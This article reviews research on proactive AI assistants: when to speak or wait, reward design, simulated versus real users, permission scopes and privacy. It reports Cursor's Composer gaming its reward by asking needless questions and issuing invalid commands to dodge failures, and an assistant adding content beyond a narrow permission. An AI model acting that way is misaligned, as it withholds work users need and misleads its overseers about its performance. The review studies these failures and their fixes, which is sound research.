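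The improvement looks larger than it is because the starting score was so low. With only two choices, either always speaking or always staying silent must score at least 0.5, so some of the gain may have come from learning a better default rather than from recognising good moments to speak.

Increasing the number of simulated people from 10 to 100 improved the timing score substantially, but increasing it to 1,000 lowered it slightly. Xuan and colleagues suggest that the extra people mostly repeated preferences already in the data.

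In another part of the study, 34 real people compared pairs of replies to everyday situations. They preferred the personalised assistant's reply in 62% of comparisons. Both options were replies, though, so the comparisons didn't test when people would have preferred silence.

### Questions that avoid a penalty

A badly designed reward can teach an agent to hold back for the wrong reason. Cursor trains its Composer model on users' reactions to the model's work, and part of the reward depends on the edits Composer makes. At one point, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't receive a penalty for code it hadn't written.

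Jackson and colleagues want Composer to ask about ambiguous requests, but their reward never gave it a reason to stop asking. Without a correction, Composer would have made far fewer edits. They noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward function to stabilise the editing rate, though they don't say exactly what they changed.

Composer's training had a similar loophole involving tool use. It discarded any example with an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid commands as failures.

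A reward for edits alone can't separate useful questions from needless ones, as an invented example shows. Suppose an edit that the user keeps is worth 1 point and one that they undo is worth −1. Composer has a 40% chance of making a good edit now. Having to answer a question is worth −0.2 points to the user, and leaving the task undone is worth −0.5.

| What the agent does | Reward for its first response | Final value to the user |
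|---|---|---|
| Edits immediately | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Asks a question that raises the chance of a good edit to 90%, then edits | 0 | 0.6 |
| Asks a question that doesn't change the chance, then edits | 0 | −0.4 |
| Asks a question and never edits | 0 | −0.7 |

If the reward covers only the first response, all three questions score equally well, and all score higher than editing. The reward can separate them only if it also measures whether the answer improved the work, how much effort and delay the question caused, and whether the agent finished the task.

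Waiting is useful when the user's next action gives the agent information that improves its help. An agent that stays silent only to avoid rejection leaves the user to do the work. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* suggests rewards of 1 for an accepted proposal, −1 for a rejected one and 0 for waiting. On their own, these would teach an agent to stay silent whenever it expected the user to reject more than half of its proposals. The environment therefore also rewards the agent if the user's goal is complete at the end.

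Coco, the desktop assistant in *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026), watches the user's screen and offers help. Learning only from reactions to its offers could teach Coco to make fewer of them, so it also tries to detect missed opportunities. It looks back for times when it stayed silent and the user then repeated the same operation, got stuck or asked an AI for help. It treats these silences as errors, although Shao and colleagues acknowledge that the user may not have wanted help.

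One of the researchers used Coco for a week, and its rules became more specific. By the second day, it had learned that a visible "TODO" often meant it could help. By the fifth, it relied more on the user's actions than on the text on the screen, offering help when the user was filling in a "TODO" but not when they were scrolling through the document to check it.

Ten other people used Coco for a week. Its score on a measure that penalises both unwanted offers and missed opportunities rose from 0.199 to 0.515. On the first day, six of the ten received no suggestions they rated helpful, but all six received some later. The study had no comparison group, and it counted a missed opportunity only when someone asked Coco for help. If people asked less often as the week went on, the score could have risen even if Coco's timing did not improve.

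### What simulated users leave out

The simulated phone user starts with a goal written in its instructions, such as scheduling a meeting with Alice. Real people may have only a vague goal, or several at once, and may change their minds. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* acknowledges that its simulated users don't reproduce fatigue, mood, multitasking or differences in how readily people trust an assistant.

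These omissions matter especially for goal inference, because a simulation replaces real behaviour with behaviour generated by a language model. An assistant that scores well has learned to interpret the simulated user, who may behave more consistently than a real person with habits and distractions.

Changing the model that plays the user can change the results substantially. In a subset of 50 phone tasks, GPT-5 mini accepted 80% of Claude 4.5 Sonnet's proposals when it played the user, but Claude accepted only 50% when it played the user itself. The paper's figures don't fully support its statement that the assistants' ranking stayed the same across three simulated users. Gemini 3 Flash had the third-highest success rate of four assistants with GPT-5 mini as the user and the highest with Qwen.

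The effect was even larger for the assistant trained on simulated users. Xuan and colleagues report that a personalised version had a timing score of 0.875 when GPT-4.1, which generated the training data, simulated the user. The score fell to 0.546 with Claude Sonnet 4 and 0.404 with Llama 3.1 70B. The assistant had apparently learned timing that suited GPT-4.1's simulated users more than timing that suits people in general.

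Jackson and colleagues find it much easier to simulate a programmer's computer than the programmer. Simulation can still easily reveal obvious failures, such as proposals that arrive before the user has read an email, without bothering anyone. But few studies have measured the effects on people. Tang and colleagues classify 13 representative datasets and studies of proactive assistants, of which 11 measured no outcomes for people and none followed the same individuals over a long period.

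### Why inferred intent isn't permission

Suppose an assistant has watched someone compare flights, check their calendar and open a payment page. It may be 99% sure that they want the Tuesday flight, but they may still not want the assistant to buy it, or to buy it now. They might be waiting for a friend to confirm the date, or want to use a different card.

Tang and colleagues therefore keep permission separate from the assistant's belief. Their model records what the user has authorised, including the purpose, the permitted actions and when the permission expires. This record can change only when the user gives verified consent, changes its scope or withdraws it. Accepting an ordinary suggestion doesn't change the record, and neither does any pattern of behaviour.

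If an assistant treated a user's actions as permission, it could gain authority by misreading them, or by prompting the actions it then took as consent. Users also couldn't predict what their clicks might authorise. Waiting can make the user's goal clearer, but it doesn't give the assistant permission unless the user chooses to grant it. If the goal is already clear and only permission is missing, the assistant should ask.

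Permission can also be narrower than the goal. In one of Pei and colleagues' scenarios, a stored instruction allowed the assistant to send a message containing only the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen3.8-27B sent exactly that, and the judge approved. Claude Opus 5.5 had read the same restriction but added a name, a place and a request about Saturday morning, which the judge considered excessive.

Permissions are looser on the simulated phone. Once the user accepts a proposal, the assistant can use every tool in every app, so agreeing to one calendar entry also gives it the technical ability to delete other events. Tang and colleagues recommend separate permission levels for reading, drafting, making reversible changes, contacting other people and making irreversible commitments.

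### The privacy cost of watching

Waiting can reduce a user's privacy even when it doesn't delay them. An assistant that records the screen to find out whether a programmer wants a file or a server may also capture private messages and a medical appointment. Asking "File or server?" would collect one fact. In the worked comparison for `loadUsers`, waiting was worth 7 points and asking was worth 6, so a privacy loss of more than 1 point from waiting would make asking the better choice.

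An assistant can reduce this loss of privacy by processing its observations on the user's own device. Coco's observer runs on a consumer graphics card, and during the study the researchers collected only counts of helpful suggestions, unhelpful suggestions and requests for help. The simulated phone's assistant receives actions, such as opening an email, instead of images of the screen, but it can still read the contents of every app.

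Local processing may make the assistant less capable. The best small model on the simulated phone succeeded on 18.5% of attempts, compared with 42% for the best large ones. *Proactive Agent Research Environment* suggests having a small model watch on the device and calling a larger one only after the user accepts a proposal, but it does not test this.

Keeping data on the device also doesn't prevent misuse by someone with access to it, such as an employer. Shao and colleagues warn that the same technology could become a surveillance tool. They call for informed consent that users can withdraw, and for controls that let users inspect, correct or reset what the assistant has learned. An and colleagues propose that an assistant explain the basis for each suggestion, for example that the user accepted the same one on the last three workdays. The user could then reply "do not use this information".
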